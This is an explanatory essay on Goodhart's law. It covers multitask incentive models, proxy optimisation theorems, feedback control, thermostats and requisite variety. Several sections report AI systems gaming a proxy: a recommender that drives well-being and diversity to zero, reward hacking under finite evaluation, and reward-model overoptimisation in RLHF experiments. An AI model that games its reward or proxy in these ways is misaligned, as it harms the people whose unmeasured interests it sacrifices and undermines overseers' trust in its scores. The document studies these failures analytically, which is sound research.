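| 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.73 |

A small error in the weight barely lowers the goal, because near the even split the gain on one task nearly makes up for the loss on the other. Leaving essays out lowers the goal by 29%. This happens even though the example has no noise, the teacher deceives nobody, and the formula for G never changes. The damage doesn't depend on extreme values either. If the teacher already spends 0.6 of a unit on facts, moving any more effort there lowers the goal.

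The last two rows show that an incomplete measure does not always do harm. If the reward leads the teacher to work twice as hard, the goal returns to 1.41 even though essays get no effort. With three units of effort, the pupils are better off than they were without the reward. Two units split evenly would help them even more, giving a goal of 2. The school may also have to pay for the extra work.

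Extra effort on facts can make up for neglected essays only because facts are worth something on their own. If facts were useless to pupils who couldn't write, the goal might instead be √(*e*₁ × *e*₂), which is zero whenever essays get no effort, however hard the teacher works on facts.

### Why a fixed wage can be best

Employers often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well. Earlier economic models could not easily explain this, because in them performance pay makes people work harder but also makes their pay depend partly on luck, so an employer with an accurate measure should base pay on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proposed that employers pay fixed wages because of what they cannot measure.

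In this model, people enjoy working up to a point, and the burden of work depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. Someone on a fixed wage will therefore do some work and divide it between tasks as the employer asks.

Suppose the history teacher willingly provides one unit of effort on a fixed wage and splits it evenly between facts and essays when asked. The school then adds a tiny bonus for exam results. An hour on facts now pays slightly more than an equally tiring hour on essays, so the teacher moves all the effort to facts, and the goal falls from 1.41 to about 1. In this version of the model, the smallest bonus does the most damage because a larger one would raise total effort, but the teacher would have to work twice as hard to bring the goal back to 1.41.

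Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if these get no attention. If the owner paid a bonus for punctuality, the builder would attend only to speed. If the owner penalised punctuality, the builder would ignore the schedule and do less work overall. A fixed fee is therefore best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why punctuality clauses are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. They acknowledge another explanation, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void such a clause.

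Tasks usually compete less completely than this. Leaving risk aside, the model's formula for the best bonus per unit of measured work is

bonus = value of that unit − (value of a unit of unmeasured work × units displaced).

Suppose a unit of either kind of work is worth 1. If an extra unit of fact teaching displaces 0.6 units of essay teaching, the best bonus is 0.4. If essay teaching is instead worth 2 per unit, the formula gives −0.2, and the school should not reward exam results even if the exam is perfectly accurate. If both are worth 1 but teaching facts makes essays easier to teach, so that an extra unit of fact teaching adds 0.3 units of essay teaching, the best bonus rises to 1.3. An employer therefore has to know both how accurate the measure is and which tasks compete.

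By the same reasoning, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it can be best for employers to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure ones to another. A school could pay one teacher a bonus for exam results and another a fixed salary for teaching essays, if it could separate the two subjects. The teacher with the bonus would then have no essay lessons to neglect.

Some business practices fit the model. Fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of their sales to the parent company, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the restaurant and so has a reason to look after it. They also cite research on electronics firms, which found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents.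 This evidence is suggestive, but firms may have had other reasons for these arrangements.

They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test, but their model doesn't require deliberate gaming of this kind.

### Distortion and risk

The economist George Baker published a related model in 1992. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the employee's circumstances vary, and the measure is an imperfect guide to how much extra effort would help in each. The employee therefore works hard at the wrong times, and the best incentive is weaker than standard theory suggests. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) distinguishes a measure's *distortion*, the extent to which it rewards the wrong mix of work, from its *risk*, the extent to which it depends on luck.

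A simple calculation shows what distortion costs. Let a unit of effort on two tasks raise the goal by *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the measure by *m*₁ and *m*₂. An effort of *e* on either task costs the employee *e*²/2, so the tasks don't compete. With a bonus of *b* per point of the measure, the employee puts in efforts of *bm*₁ and *bm*₂. The gain to the goal, minus the cost of the effort, is

*b*(*d*₁*m*₁ + *d*₂*m*₂) − *b*²(*m*₁² + *m*₂²)/2.

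This is highest when

*b* = (*d*₁*m*₁ + *d*₂*m*₂) / (*m*₁² + *m*₂²).

| Measure | Effect on goal (*d*₁, *d*₂) | Effect on measure (*m*₁, *m*₂) | Best bonus | Share of the possible net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the goal | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Omits a useful task | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Includes a useless task | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Depends mainly on a useless task | 1, 0 | 1, 3 | 0.1 | 10% |

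The share in the last column is the squared cosine of the angle between the direction that improves the goal fastest and the direction that improves the measure fastest. Omitting a useful task from the measure loses half the possible gain, but it doesn't lower the best bonus here, because effort on one task doesn't reduce effort on the other. Including a useless task lowers the best bonus, because each increase in the bonus pays for more wasted work.

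If the employee dislikes uncertain pay, luck in the measure makes the best bonus weaker still. Baker's distinction between risk and distortion matters because the two have different remedies. A longer exam on the same facts would reduce the risk by giving more consistent results, but the teacher would still have no reason to teach essays. Reducing that distortion would require a broader exam.

A high correlation between a measured and an unmeasured outcome does not stop effort from shifting to the measured one. If some year groups are much abler than others, exam results and essay writing will rise and fall together from year to year, but a bonus for exam results would still lead the teacher to neglect essay writing.

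### A proxy that leaves something out

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to the evaluation of AI systems. But neglect can occur without wages or tiredness. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers an AI system that changes the world to increase a proxy, which omits at least one of the several attributes of the world that people value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

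Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The goal is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible course of optimisation, with invented starting values.

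| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system gives up 2 points of well-being for 4 points of revenue, which is a good trade. When all four attributes are at 5, a small further trade is one for one. By the late stage, the system must give up about 7 points of diversity for each point of revenue, but it keeps trading because the proxy still rises.

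Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles at a state that maximises the proxy, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy measures. They note that this end state isn't necessarily bad, since the omitted attributes might matter very little.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Take all the states of the world that the available resources allow and that reach a given goal value. This set must be *compact* for every goal value, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or brings the goal below the given value. Compactness is likely if each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it requires, the more of it there already is. If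 this condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, continued optimisation eventually pushes the goal below any given level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example doesn't quite meet the conditions of this theorem, though they write that it does. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. In the example, the limit applies to the attributes' squares, so a diversity of −1 uses as many resources as a diversity of 1. The system therefore stops lowering diversity at zero, and the goal never falls below 14.1. The example does still show the goal falling below its starting value.

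### How low can the omitted attributes go?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for predicting failure. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The goal is *x* + *y*, but the proxy is *x* alone. The best state has both attributes at 3.32, for a goal value of 6.64. Maximising the proxy gives *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a goal value of 4.25.

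The compactness condition holds here, but whether optimisation does harm depends on the starting point. The goal falls from 6 to 4.25 if both attributes start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. The lower limit on beauty prevents a worse result. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and the goal would end at −5.68. Compactness is therefore too weak to guarantee harm when the omitted attributes have little room to fall.

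It is also too strong, because it excludes any goal with a worst possible value. Suppose someone rescales the goal so that it always lies between 0 and 1 but ranks every state as before. Maximising happiness then leads to the same state, which is still worse than a start at (3, 3). But the compactness condition fails, because every affordable state now has a goal value above zero, including states with arbitrarily negative beauty. (The condition ignores the lower limits on attributes.)

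Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every state that maximises the goal has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot give the best result.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then ends in a worse state than doing nothing.

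Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance. Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since optimisation is already known to drive the omitted attributes to their minimum. It is useful because a controller can check whether any gain in the measured attributes could make up for losing an unmeasured one completely.

In the history teacher example, whether a state without essay teaching can be better than the even split depends on total effort. With one unit of effort, every such state is worse, so Actual Balance holds. If a bonus can raise total effort to three units, Actual Balance fails, because spending all three on facts gives a goal value of 1.73, which is higher than the value from splitting one unit evenly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has fixed resources, so it cannot capture this benefit of incentives.

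### A dilemma for decision theory

According to decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected *utility*, a number that represents how good an outcome is. Neth argues that a utility function covering everything people care about would be too complicated to write down, and that a simpler one would be a proxy. If Actual Balance holds, maximising that proxy would eventually do harm. Neth concludes that decision procedures based on maximising some function are often self-defeating in the long run. Examples include cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

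This conclusion applies to someone who keeps maximising the same proxy to the end. Neth accepts that the goal may improve at first, as it did in the recommendation example, and the theorems don't establish how long the improvement lasts. A charity that uses a simple measure to choose between a few grants may never reach the harmful stage.

One response is that people need not write down a utility function, because if their preferences are consistent in certain ways, their choices will maximise one anyway. Neth replies that consistency doesn't make the preferences good, and that an AI system could have perfectly consistent preferences and still kill everyone.

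Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose limiting what the system may change. In the recommendation example, if the system had to keep diversity at 5 and well-being at 7, raising the proxy could never lower the goal, and maximising it would raise the goal from 18 to 19.2. They also suggest updating the proxy as conditions change. At the start, extra revenue adds the most to the goal for the resources it uses, and extra well-being adds the least. If the proxy consisted of those two attributes and the others were held constant, the system would set both at 5 and reach the best possible goal value of 20. Neth objects that designers would have to measure well-being to build this proxy, when they used a proxy because such attributes are difficult to measure.

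Neth more modestly suggests optimising until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether the goal is rising or falling, but even that may be hard to get. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Harm may also appear only after a delay, and a controller who sees the goal fall still has to work out whether the optimisation caused it.

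## Can good feedback control make a correlation disappear?

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a quantity and corrects it, so each correction affects the next measurement. Successful control can remove the correlation between the quantity and its causes. A collapse of the kind Goodhart described can therefore accompany an improvement in the goal.

### Friedman's thermostat

Suppose a thermostat keeps a house at 20°C all winter by making the furnace burn more fuel on cold days and less on mild ones. Someone who saw only the records would find no correlation between fuel use and indoor temperature, and might conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the house. The weather wouldn't seem to affect the indoor temperature either. The only strong correlation would be between fuel use and the weather.

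The economist Nick Rowe called this "Milton Friedman's thermostat" in a 2012 blog post quoted in Washington Monthly. His main example is a driver who keeps a steady speed on a hilly road. A passenger sees the accelerator pedal move and the road rise and fall while the speed stays the same. Any remaining changes in speed come from things the driver can't foresee, such as gusts of wind. If the driver doesn't press the pedal far enough when going uphill, the car slows whenever the pedal is pressed, and the correlation between pedal and speed has the wrong sign.

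Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, applied the thermostat comparison to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Before the mid-1980s, inflation behaved like the temperature of a room with no thermostat, and afterwards like that of a room with a fairly good one. Friedman's explanation starts from the identity that the quantity of money multiplied by its velocity (how often the average dollar is spent in a year) equals the price level multiplied by output. From 1988 to 1997 velocity rose, and the Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year. Velocity then fell, and money grew by 7.5% a year. Inflation stayed low throughout, so someone comparing money growth with inflation would see little sign that money affects prices. Friedman's article doesn't make this point about correlation. Its figures are only suggestive, because economists calculate velocity from the other three quantities and cannot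 observe the Fed responding to it.

Economists had used the argument about correlation against Friedman decades earlier. According to Peston's *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments* (1972), Kareken and Solow pointed out in 1963 that a perfectly successful monetary policy would show no correlation with economic activity. Peston proved a similar result for a simple economy with random shocks.

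For example, suppose 80% of any gap between output and its trend carries over to the next year. An extra unit of government spending raises the next year's output by one unit, and unpredictable shocks with a standard deviation of 1 hit output every year. The government sets its spending according to the current gap.

| Change in spending per unit of output above trend | Standard deviation of output | Correlation between spending and next year's output |
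|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | Undefined, because spending doesn't vary |
| −0.4 | 1.09 | −0.4 |
| −0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| −1.2 | 1.09 | 0.4 |
| −1.7 | 2.29 | 0.9 |

The best policy cancels exactly the part of the gap that would have carried over. Next year's output then depends only on an unforeseeable shock, so it has no correlation with spending. If the government responds half as strongly, the correlation is negative, even though spending raises output in every row. If it responds one and a half times as strongly, the correlation is positive, and the economy is as steady as it is under the half-strength response.

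A correlation of 0.4 can also come from a harmful policy. If only 20% of the gap carried over and the government raised spending by 0.2 for each unit of output above trend, the correlation would again be 0.4, but the policy would increase the standard deviation of output from 1.02 to 1.09. Peston concludes that the correlation gives no information about whether a policy is effective.

### Causes without correlations

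Kennaway's *When causation does not imply correlation* (2013) simulates a feedback controller with a fixed target. The controlled variable is the sum of the controller's output and a random disturbance. The output changes at a rate equal to 100 times the gap between the target and the controlled variable, so the controller responds within about a hundredth of a second, while the disturbance changes over about a second.

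| Pair of quantities | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in runs of this length. By that standard, the correlations between directly causally linked variables are negligible, while the disturbance and the output, which have no direct link, correlate almost perfectly. The disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable, which correlates with neither.

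The controller also works well, since the disturbance's standard deviation is 23 times that of the remaining error. Because the output lags very slightly behind the disturbance, the error depends mainly on how fast the disturbance is changing and hardly at all on its size.

The lack of correlation between output and controlled variable has a different cause. The controlled variable determines how fast the output changes, and a quantity that stays within limits has no long-run correlation with its own rate of change. When it falls back through a given level, it cancels what it contributed to the correlation while rising through that level. Control was poor when Kennaway tried disturbances that changed ten times as fast as the controller could respond, but the output still had no correlation with the controlled variable. A zero correlation therefore does not prove that control is good, and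 Kennaway recommends deliberately disturbing a system to find out whether something is controlling it.

Good feedback control can make the correlation between the means of control and the thing controlled disappear when the target is steady, but the two can be correlated when the target varies. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Control and Correlation* overlooks this condition when it claims that they will not correlate in any properly functioning control system. When Kennaway varied the target as much as the disturbance, the correlation between output and controlled variable was 0.72, even though the controlled variable followed the target with a correlation of 0.998. Similarly, fuel use and temperature can be correlated in a house whose owner keeps changing the thermostat setting.

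### A thermostat with a noisy sensor

Kennaway's controller reads the controlled variable exactly, but most proxies contain some error. Take an invented house in which weather and draughts would move the temperature away from its target by *d* degrees, with a standard deviation of 1. The thermostat's sensor has an independent random error *n*, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If *a* is the effect of adjusting the heating and *g* is the gain, the actual deviation from the target is

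*x* = *d* + *a*, where *a* = −*g*(*x* + *n*).

Solving these equations gives

*x* = (*d* − *gn*) / (1 + *g*)

and

reading = *x* + *n* = (*d* + *n*) / (1 + *g*).

| Gain | Standard deviation of temperature | Standard deviation of reading | Correlation between the two | Share of temperature variance due to sensor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1% |
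| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.0995 | 0.01 | 0 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.0999 | 0.001 | −0.09 | More than 99.9% |

At a gain of 100 the house is ten times as steady as it was without control, and the correlation between reading and temperature has fallen from 0.995 to zero. No other gain makes the temperature steadier. The two results go together because the covariance between reading and temperature is

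(Var(*d*) − *g* × Var(*n*)) / (1 + *g*)²,

which is zero when *g* = Var(*d*)/Var(*n*) = 100. At a lower gain, a high reading is still a sign that the house is too warm, so the thermostat could do better by reacting more strongly. At a higher gain, a high reading is a sign that the house is slightly too cold, because the thermostat has overreacted to its own sensor's errors. At the best gain, the reading contains nothing more that the thermostat could use.

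The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* uses a thermostat to argue that a targeted measure can remain a good one. The sensor does stay equally accurate, with a typical error of 0.1 degrees whether the gain is zero or 100. But at a gain of 100, the temperature varies so little that the readings no longer show which hours were warmer.

The thermostat's log also makes the control look better than it is. At a gain of 100, the readings vary by only a hundredth of a degree, while the temperature varies by a tenth. Raising the gain to 1,000 makes the readings vary a tenth as much, but the temperature varies very slightly more. As Kennaway notes, control cannot be better than the measurement it relies on, and here the temperature varies by almost exactly as much as the sensor's error.

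This calculation assumes the heating takes effect immediately. When Kennaway added a delay between the output and its effect, the controller was stable only if its gain was below about one divided by the delay. At higher gains, corrections arrive too late and the swings grow.

### What a regression can recover

The equation *x* = *d* + *a* is true at every gain, so the heating's effect on the temperature never changes. Rowe argues that a regression can't recover the corresponding effect for the car, even if it includes both the hills and the pedal (the counterparts of the weather and the heating). A skilled driver moves the pedal exactly in step with the hills, so the regression can't separate their effects. Rowe thinks an unskilled driver wouldn't help either.

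*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) gives a case where imperfect control does help. A householder adjusts the heating each morning according to the outside temperature, but makes small random errors. Given enough data, a regression then correctly estimates how the heating and the outside temperature each affect the indoor temperature, because the errors change the heating independently of the weather. Rowe is right about a driver who always presses the pedal 10% too little, because the pedal position still depends entirely on the slope of the road.

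The regression also needs a record of everything the controller responds to. In the invented house, suppose the statistician records the weather, which accounts for 90% of the variance of *d*, but not the draughts, which account for the other 10%. At a gain of 100, the regression will estimate that extra heating which actually warms the house by one degree warms it by only 0.08 degrees. Most of the variation in heating that the weather doesn't explain is a response to draughts, which cancel its effect.

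### How much of Goodhart's sentence this explains

Feedback explains Goodhart's claim, taken literally, that a regularity tends to collapse under "pressure" for "control purposes". This explanation doesn't require manipulation, unusual conditions or a change in behaviour. But Noahpinion's *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013) rejects Goodhart's wording as obviously false. Populations that wash their hands more have less infectious disease, and this remained true after governments began to promote hand-washing.

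The same post accepts another version, that financial assets stop being reliable indicators of economic trends once a government tries to regulate them. If "trends" means forces other than the government's own actions, this happens whenever the policy works, as with the thermostat. For example, if the Fed set interest rates according to financial markets' inflation expectations, those expectations would mostly reflect beliefs about the Fed.

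The hand-washing example refutes the claim that every regularity collapses under pressure, though Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend" to. The laws in the example promoted hand-washing whatever the current level of disease, so it doesn't involve feedback. Suppose officials had instead campaigned hardest wherever infections were rising. The places with the most hand-washing might then have had only average infection rates, and the correlation could have vanished even though hand-washing prevented as much disease as before.

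Feedback is a poor explanation of the British money figures that prompted Goodhart's remark, and deregulation explains the failed predictions better. If the Bank of England had been offsetting disturbances well, spending and prices would have been steady while the quantity of money varied. But Friedman writes that central banks everywhere performed badly before the 1980s and that Britain's control of inflation improved only around the middle of that decade.

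Successful control also doesn't explain cases in which the goal gets worse. As the gain rises from 0 to 100 in the invented house, the correlation disappears and the temperature becomes steadier. Feedback can do harm in other ways. Peston distinguishes a policy that makes output more variable from one that makes a stable economy unstable. In the first table, cutting spending by 1.7 for each unit of output above trend makes output more variable, and cutting it by 2 would make the economy unstable, with swings that grow every year. But this damage would be as visible in the measure as in the goal, so the controller could notice it and react less strongly.

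The damage is harder to notice when the measure has a persistent error. Kennaway points out that a candle placed near a thermostat will make the rest of the room colder. If the candle warms the sensor by 3 degrees, the average temperature of the room falls by

3*g* / (1 + *g*) degrees.

That is 1.5 degrees at a gain of 1 and 2.97 degrees at a gain of 100. At the higher gain, the average reading is only 0.03 degrees above its target. Tighter control of the reading makes the room colder. This is a causal failure, because the candle raises the reading independently of the room's temperature. The feedback then turns the error in the reading into an error in the room's temperature.

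### Whether measurement error takes over

Gordon Worley, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that Goodhart effects occur in any control system. A controller acts on a measurement, and every measurement contains some error, which the controller's actions carry into the system. Worley argues that with enough optimisation pressure, the error comes to dominate the quantity under control. Worley calls the argument "a bit handwavy" and has no proof, but concludes that people can only limit the effect, by measuring better or optimising less.

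A reader replied with the example of a government that wants fewer mosquitoes and has noisy estimates of their numbers in each county. The government would spend slightly too much in some counties and too little in others, but the number of mosquitoes would still fall. The reader saw no sense in which the error would dominate.

The invented house shows that both can be right. At a gain of 100, sensor error accounts for 99% of the remaining variance in temperature, as Worley's argument predicts. But the temperature varies by only a tenth of a degree, because the thermostat has removed nearly all the other variation. However high the gain, sensor error never shifts the temperature by more than the size of the error itself.

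This limit depends on the error staying the same size as the pressure increases. The reader accepted that extreme pressure might lead officials to bribe the people who count the mosquitoes, and Worley replied that "error" was meant to include bribery. That makes Worley's claim broader but weakens the argument for it. Better counting equipment reduces random error but doesn't stop a surveyor from writing down a false number. A proof that control systems pass on their sensors' errors would not show that bribery is inevitable.

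Another reader asked where the error was in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and can measure exactly whether it has won. A reply on the thread said its designers might have forgotten to specify other things they wanted, such as avoiding harmful side effects. In that case the program would measure wins perfectly, and the error would be that the measure left out something the designers wanted.

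### When the other side is also a controller

A proxy's error can grow as the proxy is pushed harder if the system being controlled contains its own controller. Suppose a landlord locks an office thermostat at 19°C to save fuel. A tenant who prefers 22°C puts ice next to the sensor, adding some when the office feels cool and removing some when it feels warm. The office settles at 22°C and the sensor, now 3 degrees colder than the room, at 19°C. If the landlord lowers the setting to 16°C, the tenant adds ice until the sensor is 6 degrees colder. The landlord's proxy, the sensor reading, is exactly on target in both cases, but the fuel bill doesn't fall.

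Both loops do what their owners set them up to do. The outcome is a failure for the landlord and a success for the tenant, so calling it a proxy failure means choosing whose goal counts. Addiction raises the same question. Drug use may defeat a person's long-term plans while the dopamine system, which helps the brain learn from rewards, works normally. Someone who is content to be addicted may not see this as a failure.

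Two controllers coupled in this way are a good model of adversarial failure. The sellers of rat tails in Hanoi adjusted to the bounty much as the tenant adjusts to the thermostat. The model fits other failures less well, because nothing in them adjusts in response. This is true of a sensor's random errors and of the curve that the invented school approximated with a straight line.

### Repeated correction and a fixed proxy

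A thermostat can work well even if its makers know very little about the house. Suppose they believe that one unit of heating warms the house by one degree, when the true figure is 0.8. If they supply ten units for a ten-degree rise and make no corrections, the house will warm by only 8 degrees. A thermostat that measures the result and adds two more units will bring the rise to 9.6 degrees, and another correction will bring it to 9.92. Kennaway observes that a controller needs no model of its environment as long as it can sense the variable it controls.

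The invented school's homework policy went wrong because the school extrapolated from programmes of up to four hours a week. Suppose it had instead added two hours for each new class of 1,000 pupils and measured what they learned. The average gains would have been 19.2 points at eight hours, 20 at ten and 19.2 at twelve, and the school could have gone back to ten without knowing the formula. The fall of 0.8 points would be about three and a half times its standard error, but with only ten pupils per class, noise would probably hide it.

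Measuring the proxy frequently doesn't remove the need to keep measuring the goal. When developers train a language model against a fixed reward model, they may score its outputs thousands of times, but without new human judgements they can't tell from those scores that the reward model has become unreliable.

Developers can collect new judgements on the trained model's outputs, retrain the reward model and then train the language model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They used a language model with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, so its scores served as the goal. In each round, the language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model chose the better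 answer in each pair.

With each round of correction, the small reward models came closer to the large one, and overoptimisation tended to decrease. The gains shrank after three rounds with most methods, and a little overoptimisation remained after four with all of them.

The results also depended on what carried over between rounds. Training each reward model on the judgements from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. The older judgements probably stop the language model from returning to faults that an earlier round corrected, which the new answers alone might not reveal. Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was also reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from a later version, the model often failed to recover from overoptimisation in the early rounds.

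Repeated correction had an advantage in these experiments that developers don't have, because the model that defined the goal also made every new judgement. Human judges make mistakes. More judgements can average out random mistakes, but if the judges consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, for example, each round will train that preference into the reward model again.

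## Does a more capable controller prevent the failure?

A more capable controller can prevent failures that come from observing too little or having too few ways to respond. It cannot make up for a proxy that rewards the wrong thing, and a more capable agent often makes such a proxy more harmful. *Controller capacity* is the number of states a controller can tell apart and the number of different responses it can make. A school inspectorate, for example, gains capacity by visiting more classrooms. An agent's ability is how much it can improve its score on the proxy, so a school gains ability when it finds new ways to raise its inspection grade.

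### Eight disturbances and two responses

Suppose that without heating, a house would be between 0 and 7 degrees too cold, with all eight whole numbers equally likely. The heater can only be off or warm the house by 4 degrees. The best policy is to turn it on whenever the house would be at least 4 degrees too cold. The house then ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too cold.

No policy can reduce the number of possible temperatures below four. On either setting, different kinds of weather always produce different temperatures, so each temperature can come from at most two kinds of weather, one for each setting. Eight kinds of weather therefore produce at least 8/2 = 4 temperatures.

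This is an instance of the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed in the 1950s. Ashby's *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (1991) is a reprint of a paper from that decade. If variety is measured in bits, so that eight equally likely possibilities make 3 bits and two make 1, the version in *The Law of Requisite Variety* is

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses − buffering.

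Buffering is any reduction that happens without the controller's help. The house has none, so at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits remain. If thick walls made the eight kinds of weather equivalent in pairs, buffering would be 1 bit and the house could end up at one of only two temperatures.

The law assumes that different disturbances need different responses, which is not always true. If the house had a cellar that stayed at a comfortable temperature in all weather, the owner could deal with all eight cases by moving downstairs.

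More heater settings help only if the controller can tell when to use them. A heater with eight settings could hold the house exactly at its target, but if the sensor shows only "mild" or "cold", the controller can distinguish only two cases, so at least four outcomes remain. Acting repeatedly also gives the controller more possible responses. If each hour of heating warmed the house by one degree and no heat escaped, seven hourly on-or-off decisions would be enough for all eight cases.

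### What one bit of observation can add

In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on how much observation can improve control. They measured unpredictability by *entropy*, the average of log₂(1/*p*) over the possible states, where *p* is the probability of each state. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits, and a state that is certain has an entropy of zero. Their result is

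reduction in entropy ≤ largest reduction possible without observation + information used.

The middle term is the most that an action chosen without observing the state could achieve from any starting distribution. The last term is the *mutual information* between the initial state and the controller's action, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. Each bit the controller observes can therefore add at most one bit of control.

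In the house, a blind policy can't reduce the entropy, because a fixed setting only shifts all eight temperatures by the same amount. A sensor that shows whether the house would be at least 4 degrees too cold supplies one bit. Using it cuts the entropy from 3 bits to 2, which is the largest reduction the bound allows. If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, it supplies half a bit, and the same policy cuts the entropy by about 0.39 bits.

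The bound is an upper limit and doesn't guarantee improvement. A heater wired backwards, so that it comes on only in mild weather, uses a full bit of information and still leaves eight possible temperatures. Low entropy doesn't mean a good result either, since a heating system that always left the house exactly 10 degrees too cold would have zero entropy.

### Does a good controller need a model?

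Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, seem to make a much stronger claim about what control requires. "Regulator" is their word for a controller, and they call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. What they prove is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. The proof has two steps:

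1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to one state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could instead always choose the response that leads to the more common outcome. That would make the probabilities more unequal and lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal after all.
2. Any randomness that remains must be between responses that lead to the same outcome. It achieves nothing, so the simplest regulator does without it.

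For example, suppose the controller of the house tosses a coin whenever the house would be exactly 4 degrees too cold. The entropy of the final temperature is then 2.2 bits, but it falls to 2 bits if the controller always turns the heater on in that case.

Critics object that a fixed rule for responding is not what people usually mean by a model. A heater that is always off satisfies the theorem's conclusion, because "off" is a fixed response to every state. The proof also lets the regulator respond directly to the state, so it doesn't show that a regulator must work out the state from incomplete evidence. Conant and Ashby partly anticipated the complaint. They list many possible meanings of "model" and concede that adjusting the definitions might seem to let one "make practically any assertion one likes".

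Conant and Ashby also compare two ways a controller can get information. A cow produces more heat when its blood cools, but this response can begin only after the blood has started to cool. Nerves in the skin detect cold air earlier, so the cow can respond before its blood temperature changes. Conant and Ashby consider correction after the event inferior because some variation always remains. But the room thermostat described earlier works this way and keeps the remaining variation very small.

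A controller does need something like a model under stronger conditions. Suppose it has to store a summary of its observations before it knows which decision it will face. Suppose also that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states would change the best choice in at least one possible decision. The smallest summary that always allows the best choice is then equivalent to those probabilities.

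### What a single number can carry

These limits apply to one-number proxies. Suppose each pupil at the invented school may or may not need help with each of reading, essays and dates, and that all eight combinations are equally likely. The school can offer any combination of lessons, but its test shows only how many kinds of help a pupil needs. A score of 1 fits three different combinations, and so does a score of 2. Even the best policy therefore gives only half the pupils the right lessons. Hiring more teachers would not change that, because the score carries only 1.8 of the 3 bits needed to choose the right lessons for every pupil.

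The problem is how this test combines the three results. If it gave 4 points for needing help with reading, 2 for essays and 1 for dates, every combination would have its own total from 0 to 7, and the school could give every pupil the right help. A one-number proxy limits the controller only when it gives the same value to cases that need different responses.

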